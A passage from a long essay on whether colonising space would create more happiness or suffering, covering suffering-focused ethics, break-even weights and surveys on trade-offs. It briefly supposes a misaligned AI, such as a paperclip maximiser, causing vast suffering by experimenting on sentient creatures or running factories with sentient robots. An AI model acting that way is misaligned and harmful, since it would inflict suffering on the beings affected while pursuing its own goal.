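Selection may favour values that approve of spreading, regardless of what else those values include. A civilisation that regards new life as a burden will leave few descendants, so the civilisations that fill space will tend to be those that approve of doing so. Tomasik, who cares most about suffering, thinks this selection works against people like him. It looks less alarming to a classical utilitarian, and may even help, since people who think more life is better are closer to wanting hedonium than others are. But neither Locusts nor people who want more life necessarily care how each life feels.

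### Suffering that nobody intends

Agents that are indifferent to others' suffering can do enormous harm. Slave owners wanted cheap labour and meat eaters want meat, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge that in both cases the harm to the victims outweighs the gain. Orthogonal values can also conflict in practice. Conservationists want to preserve ecosystems and don't want wild animals to suffer, but they will oppose anyone who wants to shrink habitats to prevent that suffering.

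Tomasik lists ways a spacefaring civilisation could repeat this on a larger scale. Settlers might spread wildlife to other planets. Scientists might simulate evolution many times, including vast numbers of animals that die painfully soon after birth. Rival powers might simulate wars in detail to plan for them. Useful programs that learn from reward and punishment might feel something like pain. A civilisation that used a star's whole energy output could run so many minds that total suffering would grow unless very few of them suffered.

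Misaligned AI belongs mostly in this category. A paperclip maximiser might experiment on sentient creatures, or run its mines and factories with sentient robots. Tomasik thinks some such systems would cause much more suffering than an AI with humane values, and others would cause less. For one calculation, he assumes a 50% chance that forces without human compassion will control any colonisation from Earth. He suspects this is too low, given how often the dominant powers on Earth have changed.

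Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that such futures are likely, but deny that they would contain as much suffering as a deliberately optimised future would contain happiness, because a worker's mind would be designed for a task rather than to feel as much as possible. They compare it to a human body, which spends about 20% of its energy on the brain, only part of that on conscious experience, and only part of that on experiences at their peak. They also think that a little concern for these minds could greatly reduce their suffering, since designers could probably remove most of it and keep most of the minds' productivity.

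A simple example shows how far this reply holds. Suppose a civilisation uses 99% of its resources for production, creating 1 unit of net suffering per unit of resources, while altruists use the remaining 1% to create happiness. If the altruists' resources are 1,000 times as effective, they create 10 units of happiness for every 0.99 units of suffering. If they are only 100 times as effective, the two roughly cancel. Unintended suffering can therefore make the total negative if nobody deliberately creates happiness, or if doing so is much less efficient than its supporters expect.

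Nobody knows what a digital worker's default welfare would be, and it could be positive. In a comment on Dickens's essay, Kaj Sotala, who studies risks of vast suffering, reports an argument that people are "not evil, just lazy", and so will drop cruel methods once kinder ones are cheaper. The argument allows for exceptions. For example, filling a simulated game with sentient characters might be the easiest way to make it good.

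### Cruel rulers and threats

Suffering on the scale of hedonium probably requires somebody who intends it. One possible cause is a sadistic ruler whom nobody can restrain. The optimists' point about laws does not apply there, because no majority could object. If someone picked a ruler at random from the imaginary society in which 5% want to torment a group, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of picking one of them. Real rulers aren't chosen at random, and the people who fight hardest for absolute power may be crueller than average. Tomasik notes that regimes in which a few oppress many were very common historically and are still widespread. However, most oppressors have wanted obedience or wealth and used suffering as a means, which makes them closer to indifferent agents than to makers of dolorium.

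A second cause is extortion. An agent who doesn't care about suffering might threaten to create it to extract something from an agent who does. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such conflicts to consume few resources, because they leave everyone worse off and advanced civilisations should be good at avoiding them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* takes the danger more seriously and concludes that threats could cancel or even reverse what altruists gain by bargaining.

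Threats, unlike sadism, link the probability of dolorium to that of hedonium. Threatening to create dolorium might make sense against rich, powerful agents devoted to welfare, but not against a paperclip maximiser. Those welfare-devoted agents are also the ones who might build hedonium. So whatever makes hedonium more likely may also make dolorium more likely, and someone who raises her estimate of the first should revise her estimate of the second too.

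The same future could also contain both optimised happiness and optimised suffering. Suppose agents put 95% of optimised resources into hedonium and extortionists put the other 5% into carrying out threats, with equal efficiency. Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight would find this future worth 90% as much as one with only hedonium. Someone who thinks it takes 19 units of happiness to offset one of suffering would find it worth nothing.

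### How narrow the target is

Agents who mean well may still fail to create a very good future if, as many people think, a good life needs knowledge, friendship, freedom and achievement as well as pleasure. If a very good future has to contain all of these, lacking any one of them is enough to fail. Intense suffering alone, however, seems enough to make a future very bad. The philosopher Thomas Hurka compares a world that contains only intense, mindless pleasure with one that contains only intense physical pain. The first may be good but is surely not very good, while the second is far worse than nothing.

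Sotala connects this with what biologists call the Anna Karenina principle: where many things have to go right together, a single failure can spoil the result. Someone who thinks value works this way will expect most imperfect futures to contain plenty of ordinary suffering and little of what she cares about. She may therefore judge them bad on balance, even if nobody in them wished anyone harm. Rare ideal futures could still outweigh the rest if they were large enough, but a world of real relationships takes more resources per unit of value than a uniform mass of pleasure.

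A hedonist can reject the whole argument. If pleasure is all that matters, the good is as simple as the bad, and Hurka's first world is extremely good. So the objection from complex value is most persuasive to people who already saw little value in hedonium.

Forethought's essays on the quality of the long-term future develop the same concern without giving suffering special weight. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a future of great abundance, a utopia by common-sense standards, could contain a moral catastrophe that its inhabitants did not notice. They treat the value of a future as several factors multiplied together. With ten factors, each at 80% of its best level, the future reaches only 11% of the best possible value. If one factor is at 1% and the other nine are perfect, the total is 1%.

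In the collected *Better Futures* series, MacAskill (2025) calls a moral view "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best by its standards. The view behind hedonium is about as fussy as a view can be, because it implies that even a galaxy of contented people would have only a small part of the value possible.

People might bring about even a very specific kind of future if they agreed on what it was. Some expect a sufficiently advanced intelligence to discover the moral truth and act on it. Tomasik doubts that there is a moral truth, and sees no reason a superintelligence would care about it if there were. After all, many brilliant people know how farm animals suffer and eat meat anyway. *Convergence and Compromise* also argues that reflection is unlikely to produce agreement. If there are moral truths, the correct view may be too alien to motivate anyone. If there are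 none, people who start from different values are unlikely to converge on such a specific goal.

Dickens also raises the problem that there may be no single answer to what a person would value after ideal reflection. What she ends up valuing could depend on the order in which she heard the arguments, or on which new experiences counted as reflection and which as damage. He considers this a fairly weak reason for pessimism, because anyone who distrusts the outcome of long reflection has little reason to trust her present values instead.

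Forethought considers partial agreement combined with trade a more plausible route to a great future than agreement alone, because a minority that cared about the good could secure a lot of it. People who mostly care about their own lives and communities have little use for a galaxy a billion light years away, so they could trade it to those who want as much happiness as possible and would value it highly. Tomasik makes the more general point that any two factions can gain from a deal if each cares less about additional control the more it already has.

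A minority could use trade to acquire resources for creating happiness. If it bought 1% of a civilisation's resources and used them 1,000 times as effectively as ordinary people use theirs, it would create about ten times as much happiness as everyone else combined. Estimates of the chance of a happiness-optimised future should therefore include cases where someone uses even a small share of resources this way, as well as cases where a whole civilisation does.

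But trade requires a willing buyer. Dickens observes that societies have tended to abolish injustices such as slavery once they stopped being profitable. Poverty and factory farming may end for the same reason. Creating happy strangers will probably never be profitable, so he sees no similar trend towards creating them. Forethought agrees that a near-best future is unlikely to arise as a by-product of self-interest.

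Buyers might also want incompatible things. In the EA Forum discussion *What are your thoughts on A longtermist critique*, one participant argues that two-thirds of humanity could consider filling the universe with human brains tuned to a single value much worse than extinction. A hedonist could leave this disapproval out of the calculation, since it would not itself make the brains unhappy, but it would still give the majority a reason to prevent the project.

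### The probabilities people have given

Few people have put numbers on any of this, and their estimates are for different questions. Tomasik has put a figure on his view that colonisation would probably increase suffering. He also published a list of predictions, including "Human-inspired colonization of space will cause net suffering if it happens". Dickens and Pablo Stafforini, a classical utilitarian with a strong record on the forecasting site Metaculus, each gave their own probabilities for the list.

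Dickens later polled a Facebook group for effective altruists and got 12 responses. He also cites an estimate from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* and a 2017 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI experts about the effects of advanced AI.

| Source | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomasik, 2019 | Will colonisation cause more suffering than it reduces, leaving happiness aside? | About 70% |
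| Tomasik's list | Will human-inspired colonisation cause "net suffering"? | Tomasik 72%, Dickens 40%, Stafforini 1% |
| Tomasik, September 2020 | Will it create more suffering than happiness, as a typical classical utilitarian measures them? | Slightly under 50% |
| Ord, 2020 | Will humanity avoid every existential catastrophe and achieve something close to its best future? | About 50% |
| Poll, 2020 | Will humanity achieve its long-term potential? | Median 8%, mean 19% |
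| Dickens, 2020 | Will civilisation achieve its potential? | 2% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2017 | Will the outcome of AI be "extremely bad (e.g human extinction)"? | Median 5% |

The gap between 72% and 1% comes mostly from a misunderstanding. Tomasik meant to ask whether suffering would increase, but Stafforini thought he was asking whether suffering would exceed happiness. Stafforini's answer to the question Tomasik meant was 99%, higher than Tomasik's own. When the confusion came up in the comments on Dickens's essay, Stafforini said he no longer endorsed either figure. Tomasik rewrote his question and then answered the one Stafforini had in mind.

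The writer who gave that answer, just under 50%, cares mainly about suffering. He would start from even odds, because it is unclear whether a random collection of minds contains more happiness or more suffering. But he thinks a few improbable scenarios, very good or very bad, may dominate the expected value, and that the very good ones are plausibly more likely. In another discussion he called it reasonable to think that expected happiness exceeds expected suffering by a factor of 2 to 50, if one trades them off as ordinary people do. He regards those trade-offs as "insane", and by his own trade-offs the future is almost certainly negative in expectation. His disagreement with the optimists is therefore more about how much suffering matters than about what will happen.

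The estimates of success are harder to use. Ord's 50% is 25 times Dickens's 2%, and answers to every question in the poll ranged from 0.1% or less to 90% or more. Part of the spread must come from different readings of the word "potential". Most of the poll's respondents seemed to mean something as ambitious as Dickens did, such as a civilisation spread through space or beings capable of much greater happiness than ours. But someone could also think a galaxy of free and flourishing people would fulfil humanity's potential, and that might be the ordinary flourishing of future B rather than a happiness-optimised future.

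The 5% figure from AI experts has a similar defect for bad outcomes, because it combines extinction, which may leave an empty universe, with outcomes far worse than an empty universe. None of these questions covers how likely anyone is to deliberately create suffering on a vast scale.

Most people do not seem to expect either extreme. Stefan Schubert, a researcher who commented on Dickens's essay, reported a study in which participants rated how good the world would become if humanity survived for a very long time. On a scale where 4 meant about as good as the present and 7 meant much better, the average rating was 4.48.

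## How to weigh happiness against suffering when each can offset the other

Two people can agree on the probability of every future and still disagree about whether colonising space would be good. They may disagree about the empirical question of how much pleasure or pain a joule of energy can produce, or about the moral question of how much a given amount of each matters. People often confuse the two. Someone who says the worst pain is worse than the best pleasure is good may mean that pain can be more intense, or that pain matters more than equally intense pleasure. Evidence for one claim need not support the other.

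### How much pleasure or pain a joule can produce

Shulman's estimate of the net pleasure from colonising the galaxy, in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, deals with the empirical question. In symbols, it is:

(expected hedonium × H) − (expected dolorium × D)

H is the number of units of pleasure that hedonium produces per joule, and D is the number of units of pain that dolorium produces per joule. This D is unrelated to future D in the five-future example. If we expect agents to spend ten times as much energy on hedonium as on dolorium, pleasure outweighs pain when H equals D, and the two cancel out when D is ten times H. The five-future example in effect assumes that H equals D, because it gives futures D and E similar resources and 1,000 units each.

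Pain seems to have a wider range than pleasure in human life, and Shulman explains this by evolution. An animal that dies of an injury loses all its future offspring, while a single mating gains it a few at most. Natural selection may therefore have made the pain of deadly injury stronger than the pleasure of sex. Someone who builds hedonium doesn't need feelings to guide an animal's behaviour, so they can set pleasure to its maximum. Pleasure and pain may both require a mind that can reflect on its feelings, remember them and act on them, but Shulman expects these requirements to be similar for both, so his default guess is that H = D. The argument removes one reason to think that pain is more efficient, but it isn't evidence that the two rates are equal.

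In the comments, the essayist Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so we shouldn't expect as many pleasant mental states as painful ones. Gwern added that stimulating peripheral nerves is enough to cause horrific pain, while pleasure seems hard to induce. Shulman replied that these facts describe evolved animals, and that an engineer need not copy the way animals produce pain and pleasure. Damage happens in a particular place and is easy to detect, so evolution produced fairly direct connections between certain nerves and pain. Things that are good for an animal are harder to identify, so their connections to pleasure are less direct.

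Gwern also argued that if painful states are disordered (high in entropy) and pleasant ones ordered, pleasure will always be harder to create and maintain. Shulman answered that this link also comes from evolution, which attached pain to bodily malfunction. Gwern's last version of the argument is harder to dismiss. A mind that cares about the outside world and knows the truth about it will be satisfied only if somebody arranges the world to suit it, which takes a lot of work. This doesn't apply to hedonium, whose pleasure need not depend on anything outside it, but it suggests that happy people with real projects would take more resources per unit of happiness.

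Knutsson (2017), replying to Shulman, points out that H and D leave out the resources needed to produce the hardware and its software. Dolorium might take fewer resources to make even if it took no fewer to run. A civilisation that filled galaxies with copies of one design would need very little design work per copy, but that work matters more for agents with few resources, such as an extortionist who wants to make a credible threat.

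Magnus Vinding questions the assumption of symmetry. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, he suggests that needs and cravings may motivate animals both to avoid harm and to seek gains. What we call pleasure might then be relief from a need, with nothing better than perfect contentment. Some Epicureans similarly held that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If that is right, the best pleasure does not mirror the worst pain, H is in effect zero, and a galaxy of hedonium is no better than an empty one.

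Vinding cites a meditator, Roger Thisdell, who reports many states of unusual bliss and still denies that pleasure exists as a positive. Plenty of people would report the opposite, and human introspection is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built. Vinding also thinks competition could preserve the old imbalance, because intense suffering may motivate future minds as effectively as it motivated animals. This is a reason to expect more suffering among digital workers, as in future C. It matters little for H and D, since the makers of hedonium and dolorium don't need to motivate anything.

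### Whether pleasure and pain share a unit

Knutsson's main objection is that nobody has explained what a unit of pleasure or pain is. Suppose someone asks whether a joule of energy can produce more fear or more pride, measured in "fearons" and "pridons". We can't answer until we know what counts as one fearon or one pridon. Knutsson thinks the same is true of pleasure and pain, and that it may not make sense to subtract one from the other.

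One academic proposal is to count *just noticeable differences*, the smallest changes in a feeling that its subject can detect. Experimenters might manage this with people who feel moderate pleasure or pain, but it is far less clear how to do it with a fish or a machine. The count might also seem misleading for a machine that produced as many of these differences as possible, because it could go through a huge number of them without suffering severely.

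Shulman thinks the symmetry holds if we measure pleasure and pain using data such as the choices agents make and the number of neurons, or their equivalents, involved. But we can't compare the neurons behind equal amounts of pleasure and pain unless we already know when the amounts are equal. Also, we can only study the choices of humans and other animals, and Shulman himself thinks our experience may mislead us about what feelings are possible.

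Another approach defines the units by preference, so that one unit of happiness is whatever makes up for one unit of suffering. This gives a usable scale, but the measurements then include a moral judgement about how the two compare. Suppose a minute of joy and a minute of pain use the same energy, and someone wants ten minutes of the joy to make up for one minute of the pain. She can describe the pain as ten times larger and set *w* at 1, or describe the two as equal and set *w* at 10, and her decisions will be the same. But if she describes the pain as ten times larger and also sets *w* at 10, she will give it a hundred times the weight of the joy.

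The same ambiguity affects Shulman's suggestion to distinguish traditional utilitarians from "negative-biased" ones by the trade-offs they would make between hedonium and dolorium. Knutsson objects that two people might choose differently because they disagree about energy efficiency, even if both give equal weight to equal amounts of pleasure and pain. He prefers the standard definition, on which a weak negative utilitarian gives a quantity of pain more weight than the same quantity of pleasure.

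The largest total per joule may also come from fairly mild feelings. A given amount of energy might run one ecstatic mind or a million mildly contented ones, and a hedonistic utilitarian would choose whichever produced the larger sum. H could therefore equal D even if pain could be far more intense than any pleasure. Someone who gives special weight to extreme suffering needs to know how the suffering is distributed as well as how much there is.

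If it makes no sense to add up pleasure and pain, neither optimists nor pessimists can calculate a total. Rough comparisons probably do make sense, since nearly everyone would call a stubbed toe less intense than a severe depression. But rough comparisons can show whether the total is positive or negative only when expected happiness and weighted expected suffering are far apart.

### Whether equal amounts matter equally

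Even if the best pleasure were as intense as the worst pain, the two might not matter equally. Vinding thinks defenders of equal weights rarely address what he considers the view's worst implication. If a unit of happiness always cancels a unit of suffering, torturing some people for others' pleasure makes the outcome better whenever the pleasure even slightly exceeds the suffering. Defenders usually reply that nobody should do this in practice, or that the case is unrealistic. Vinding answers that we face a similar trade-off whenever we choose between preventing extreme suffering and creating happy beings.

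A higher weight doesn't remove this implication. With *w* at 1,000, the torture still makes the outcome better if enough people enjoy it. The example is therefore a reason to accept either a lexical view, on which no amount of pleasure is enough, or a moral rule against torturing people even when the outcome would be better, rather than a reason to choose any particular finite weight.

Shulman suspects that people give suffering extra weight partly because they have never felt pleasures as intense as hedonium's, and that someone who had experienced both extremes would give it less extra weight. Vinding replies that most of us have also never felt anything close to the worst suffering. He quotes the writer Anthony DiGiovanni, who still gives priority to suffering even when the happiness is clearly more intense. Vinding adds that evolution may have biased us the other way. The philosopher Thomas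 Metzinger describes an "existence bias", a readiness to do almost anything to go on existing, which could make us too willing to believe that pleasure compensates for pain. Both biases are plausible, but nobody knows how strong either is, so we can't use them to determine *w*.

### The break-even weight

In the five-future example, expected happiness is 10.549 and expected suffering is 2.194. The *break-even weight* is the value of *w* at which they cancel out:

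10.549 ÷ 2.194 ≈ 4.8

Classical utilitarians set *w* at 1 and judge the prospect good, while anyone whose *w* is above 4.8 judges it bad. A person with a *w* of 3 is suffering-focused but still gets an expected value of about +4. Whether someone with a suffering-focused view should hope for such a future therefore depends on how high her *w* is.

The table below shows how changes in futures D and E affect the break-even weight. Any added probability comes from future A, the future without colonisation, and any probability removed goes back to it.

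| Change to the example | Expected happiness | Expected suffering | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.549 | 2.194 | 4.8 |
| D has a 2% chance | 20.549 | 2.194 | 9.4 |
| D has a 10% chance | 100.549 | 2.194 | 46 |
| D holds 1,000,000 units | 10,000.549 | 2.194 | 4,558 |
| E has no chance | 10.549 | 1.194 | 8.8 |
| E has a 1% chance | 10.549 | 11.194 | 0.94 |
| E holds 1,000,000 units | 10.549 | 1,001.194 | 0.011 |
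| D and E both hold 1,000,000 units | 10,000.549 | 1,001.194 | 9.99 |

Because D supplies 95% of the expected happiness, making it more likely or larger raises the break-even weight almost in proportion. A good enough future can therefore outweigh the suffering at any finite weight. Even someone who sets *w* at a million must call the prospect good if D contains more than about 220 million units and nothing else changes. Making E more likely or larger lowers the break-even weight, and a 1% chance of E is enough to bring it below 1.

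In the last row, both extremes grow together, so the break-even weight levels off at 10, the ratio of D's probability to E's. In Shulman's terms, it approaches (expected hedonium × H) divided by (expected dolorium × D). Suppose someone with a *w* of 20 learns that optimised matter is a thousand times more efficient than she thought, for pleasure and pain alike. By her weighting, the prospect is now worse. To change her mind, she would need evidence that hedonium is likelier, or more efficient, relative to dolorium. That evidence may be hard to find if hedonium and threats to create dolorium tend to become likelier together.

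### Tomasik's range of 2 to 50

Tomasik accepted a range of 2 to 50 for the ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering, measured in units based on ordinary people's trade-offs. An ordinary person's *w* is 1 in those units, so the true ratio is also the break-even weight. The future is bad in expectation for anyone who weighs suffering more than that many times as heavily as ordinary people do.

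His example of an ordinary trade-off is accepting a minute of medieval torture in exchange for a few days or weeks of good life. If the ordinary amount is one week, someone who applies the same multiplier to all suffering would be at the bottom of the range if they required two weeks, and at the top if they required 50 weeks, or about a year. Tomasik's own rate is well above the top. He still thinks there is about a 30% chance that it would be better for life from Earth to colonise space, because it might prevent suffering elsewhere.

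Tomasik rejects the ordinary rates because he thinks they greatly understate how bad extreme suffering is. Another participant in the discussion said that by calling them "insane" he meant only that they were very different from his own, since he admits there is no reason to favour his rate over anyone else's. But there are reasons to doubt that people judge such trade-offs well. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tradeoffs between good and bad parts of lives* notes that many people have never experienced extreme suffering and may not understand how bad it can be. It asks whether torture victims would relive their torture for any amount of good life, and whether people judge pain differently afterwards than at the time.

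A comfortable person may be unable to imagine agony, and a person in agony may be unable to care about years of later happiness, so neither is obviously the better judge. One reply is to trust people who know a pain well and accept it again for something they want. Many women who have been through labour choose to have another child, and some workers stay in jobs where they are often hurt. But memories of pain fade, and accepting pain for one's own benefit does not show that it is right to impose pain on someone else. These cases also involve pain much less severe than torture.

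### What people say in surveys

The few surveys on this question suggest that the trade-offs Tomasik considers ordinary may not be. In *A Small Mechanical Turk Survey on Ethics and Animal Welfare*, Tomasik asked about 100 people in 2015 to imagine a genie who would burn them in petrol flames for one minute and add happy, youthful years to the end of their lives. Most wanted many years in return, and almost half would not accept for any number. Many respondents were therefore past the top of his range, at least for burning. He was surprised that so many people shared his aversion.

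He acknowledges several weaknesses in the survey. Respondents might have distrusted the genie, expected permanent burns or not wanted extra years of life. The large numbers in the answer options might also have raised their answers. And the survey measures ratios of durations, which have to be adjusted for intensity to get *w*. Someone who accepts a year of happiness for a minute of burning is asking for about 526,000 minutes of happiness per minute of pain, but if burning is 1,000 times as intense as ordinary happiness, her *w* is only about 526.

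The most direct evidence is a pilot study by Rozin and Royzman, described in *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022). Fourteen people imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and someone else ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. None would press it, and when asked how much pleasure would change their minds, none named less than 800 minutes. If many people each received one minute of pleasure instead, all but one participant said that no number of people would be enough.

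Refusing to press a button may reflect reluctance to hurt someone rather than a judgement about which outcome is better. Caviola and colleagues therefore described a world of 1,000 people, some happy and some unhappy, and asked Americans online what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. In the first study, the happy people felt as if they were falling in love and the unhappy people felt as if they were being tortured. The second used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable. In the third, the researchers told participants that the happiness and suffering were mild and exactly equal in intensity.

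| Study | Participants | What they compared | Average share who must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 474 | Falling in love and torture | 76% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 356 | Extreme happiness and extreme suffering | 72% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 356 | Mild happiness and extreme suffering | 82% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 356 | Extreme happiness and mild suffering | 62% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 356 | Mild happiness and mild suffering | 65% | 1.8 |
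| 3 | 278 | Mild happiness and suffering of equal intensity | 62% | 1.6 |

The participant numbers are totals for each study, and the researchers split those participants among different versions of the question. In the first and third studies, they instead asked some participants how much of each life must be happy, and the average answers were almost the same.

The ratio of about three to one in the first study does not show that people give suffering three times the weight, because participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. The third study was designed to rule this out. Participants read that anyone in the hypothetical world would consider an hour of the happiness followed by an hour of the suffering exactly neutral overall. They still wanted about 1.5 times as much happiness as suffering on average, which suggests that participants give suffering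 some extra moral weight. But many weighed the two almost equally. The most common answer was 51% happiness, and 37% of participants thought that 50% or 51% was enough.

All the ratios in the table are below the example's break-even weight of 4.8. However, the answers from the second study make little sense as weights. If mild means 1 and extreme means 100 on the scale, requiring 62% of people to be in extreme bliss to offset mild unhappiness in the rest implies a *w* of about 160. Accepting mild happiness in 82% as enough to offset extreme suffering in the other 18% implies a *w* of about 0.05. These are average answers from different groups, but the groups came from the same pool. Participants' answers did vary with intensity, but far less than any consistent weighting would require.

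Wording also changed the answers. In one of the team's pilot studies, participants said how many times more extremely happy than extremely unhappy people the world would need, instead of giving a percentage. The median answer was 8.5, which would make the example's future bad. In another pilot, 172 people imagined a button that would create a new world with 10 people who generally suffer. The median respondent would press it only if the world also had at least 1,000 generally happy people, a ratio of 100 to 1.

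The main studies also asked only what share of people must be happy for a world to be good. A reviewer suggested asking what share must be unhappy for it to be bad. If someone answers 62% to both questions, she treats happiness and suffering symmetrically and considers the worlds in between neither good nor bad.

Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people about adding one person to a neutral world of a million people. On a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral, the average rating was 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 for adding an extremely unhappy one. The researchers had expected the unhappy person to matter more, but they found no significant difference in how far the two ratings were from neutral.

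Others have drawn large conclusions from these surveys. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues that the average person's views favour preventing futures with large numbers of miserable beings. Contestabile (2022), in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, applies the asymmetry found in the surveys to people's ratings of their own lives in the World Happiness Report, and gets a negative total for humanity. That result depends on numbers that can change a great deal with a question's wording. The surveys are better evidence that many people give suffering some extra weight than of how much extra weight they give it.

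### What any finite weight commits one to

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, sets out an argument that threatens every finite weight, high or low. It has two main premises:

1. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
2. However many excellent lives we add to a population, adding enough lives that are not worth living makes the outcome worse overall.

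Mogensen also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking. From these assumptions he first shows that even one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad ones. Suppose instead that one tortured life were at least as good as some number of barely bad lives, say 1,000. Then two tortured lives would be at least as good as 2,000 barely bad ones, and so on for any number of tortured lives, which contradicts premise 1.

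By premise 2, enough barely bad lives outweigh any number of excellent ones. A single tortured life is worse than all those barely bad lives, so it also outweighs any number of excellent ones. No finite *w* can produce this lexical conclusion.

Anyone who adds up welfare with a finite weight has to reject premise 1. If a tortured life contains a million units of suffering and a barely bad life contains one, then a million and one barely bad lives are worse than the tortured life. Raising *w* doesn't change this, because it multiplies both sides. This view implies what philosophers call the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, that some vast population of people with almost worthwhile lives would be worse than ten billion people living long lives in unrelieved agony. Many philosophers find this very hard to believe, although Mogensen cites three, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, who don't see what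 is repugnant about it.

Someone who instead rejects premise 2 holds that some lives are so good that no number of barely bad ones can outweigh them. Mogensen describes a theory that ranks lives first by deep goods such as autonomy or meaning, and only then by trivial pleasures and pains. Under that theory, a few excellent human lives could outweigh the slightly bad lives of any number of digital workers. But hedonium might have none of the deep goods, in which case a galaxy of it would count for less than one meaningful life.

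Rejecting the other assumptions does less to avoid the conclusion. If some populations can't be compared, the two premises still imply that some finite number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of happiness. Mogensen suggests that ten billion might be a reasonable figure, which is small compared with the population a civilisation in space could reach. He does not endorse the lexical conclusion and treats the argument as a possible reason to accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion or to give up premise 2. Someone who can do neither has to accept that even a future full of hedonium would be worse than an empty universe if it contained enough tortured lives.

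## When no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering

If someone gives suffering a finite weight, however large, a big enough future D will make up for the suffering. But on some moral views, no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. Someone who holds such a view can accept every probability in the five-future example and every claim about what hedonium could yield, and still deny that a larger D could make the whole prospect good.

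### Three views that rule out the exchange

Strict *negative utilitarianism*, as Knutsson and Vinding define it, is an impartial view concerned only with minimising suffering or ill-being. The idea goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure". Ord explains in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* that Popper meant this as one of three rules of thumb for public policy. Popper's critic R. N. Smart named the view and attacked it as a complete moral theory.

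A negative utilitarian ignores the happiness column of the example. Her total is the expected suffering with a minus sign, −2.194, whether D contains 1,000 units of happiness or a million. She considers D as good as A, the future without colonisation, because neither contains any suffering. But if D contained one unit of suffering alongside its 1,000 units of happiness, she would rank it below B, which contains 0.2 units of suffering.

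*Lexical views* give happiness some value but give suffering priority over it. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Ord distinguishes an extreme version, on which no happiness can outweigh even the slightest suffering, from a threshold version, on which only sufficiently bad suffering has this priority. The threshold can apply to whole lives, as in Mogensen's argument about tortured lives, or to single experiences, so a minute of burning might cross it even in an otherwise happy life.

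According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods "outweighing" suffering*, the philosopher Clark Wolf believes that pleasure is good in itself but can't cancel out suffering, because it isn't a true opposite of suffering.

Someone who accepts a threshold has to keep two accounts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 0.001 of the suffering in B, 0.5 of the suffering in C and all of the suffering in E is above the threshold. Expected extreme suffering is then:

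0.30 × 0.001 + 0.189 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1,000 ≈ 1.095

With *w* at 1, everything else comes to about +9.45. But A contains no extreme suffering, so the first account makes the prospect worse than A. The second account matters only when two options contain exactly the same amount of extreme suffering, as D and A do, and D is better than A by 1,000 units. So a person with a lexical view can welcome hedonium, but she can't accept any increase in extreme suffering to get it.

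On *minimalist views*, a life can be free of problems but never better than that. One example is *antifrustrationism*, on which a frustrated desire is bad but a satisfied desire is no better than never having had the desire. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding connects views like this with some strands of Buddhism. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) says that when he examines his experiences carefully, he can't find any that are above neutral. At what people usually call the high points of life, he has mainly felt relief. He thinks people who report positive experiences may classify the same experiences differently, and he doesn't insist that they are wrong about what they feel.

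A strict negative utilitarian could agree that hedonium feels wonderful and still give it no weight, whereas a minimalist thinks it has no positive value to weigh. Both consider D no better than A. But an antifrustrationist would have to recalculate the suffering column, because they count a thwarted ambition as bad even if it doesn't hurt. On this view, hedonium with no desires would be perfect, but future B, full of people with ambitions, might score below −0.2.

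| View | Value of D | Effect of making D a thousand times larger | Whole prospect compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | +1,000 | The prospect becomes far better | Better |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | 0 | None | Worse |
| Lexical view with a threshold | +1,000, but unable to offset extreme suffering | None on the comparison with A | Worse |
| Minimalist view | 0 | None | Worse |

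People can move between these views. Tomasik, in *Omelas and Space Colonization*, says that from 2013 he thought happiness had no value in itself. By 2022 he again thought it had a tiny amount of value, but still held that no amount of intense happiness could outweigh extreme suffering.

### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

One of the main arguments for these views is that the alternatives permit too much. The *Very Repugnant Conclusion*, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius formulated as an objection to the total view, says this:

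For any world W1, however large, in which everyone is very happy and nobody suffers, there is a better world W2. W2 contains more people whose lives are nothing but suffering than W1 has people in total, and everyone else in W2 has a life barely worth living.

Suppose that W1 has 10 billion people with 100 units of happiness each, a total of 10^12. W2 has 20 billion people with 100 units of suffering each. The rest of its people have one unit of happiness each and no suffering. W2 becomes better than W1 once the number of barely happy people exceeds:

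- 3 trillion if *w* is 1
- about 2,000 trillion if *w* is 1,000
- about 2 million trillion if *w* is a million

So the conclusion still holds with a higher weight. W2 just needs more people, and all these populations are tiny compared with the 10^45 lives that Newberry estimates the affectable universe could support.

Anthony DiGiovanni, whose arguments Vinding cites, proposes the *Perfection Dominance Principle*, which rules the conclusion out. According to the principle, a world where every being experiences arbitrarily great value and nothing bad is no worse than a world with arbitrarily many beings who experience only arbitrarily great disvalue, even if the second world also contains other beings.

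This is hard to deny, but it has less bearing on colonisation than it seems to. It compares a perfect world with a partly terrible one, while colonisation is a choice between a partly terrible universe and an almost empty one. Someone could rank every perfect world above every flawed one and still prefer some flawed worlds to nothing. To conclude that an empty universe is better, they would also have to accept the disputed claim that the happiness in a flawed world can't make up for its worst suffering.

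### Omelas

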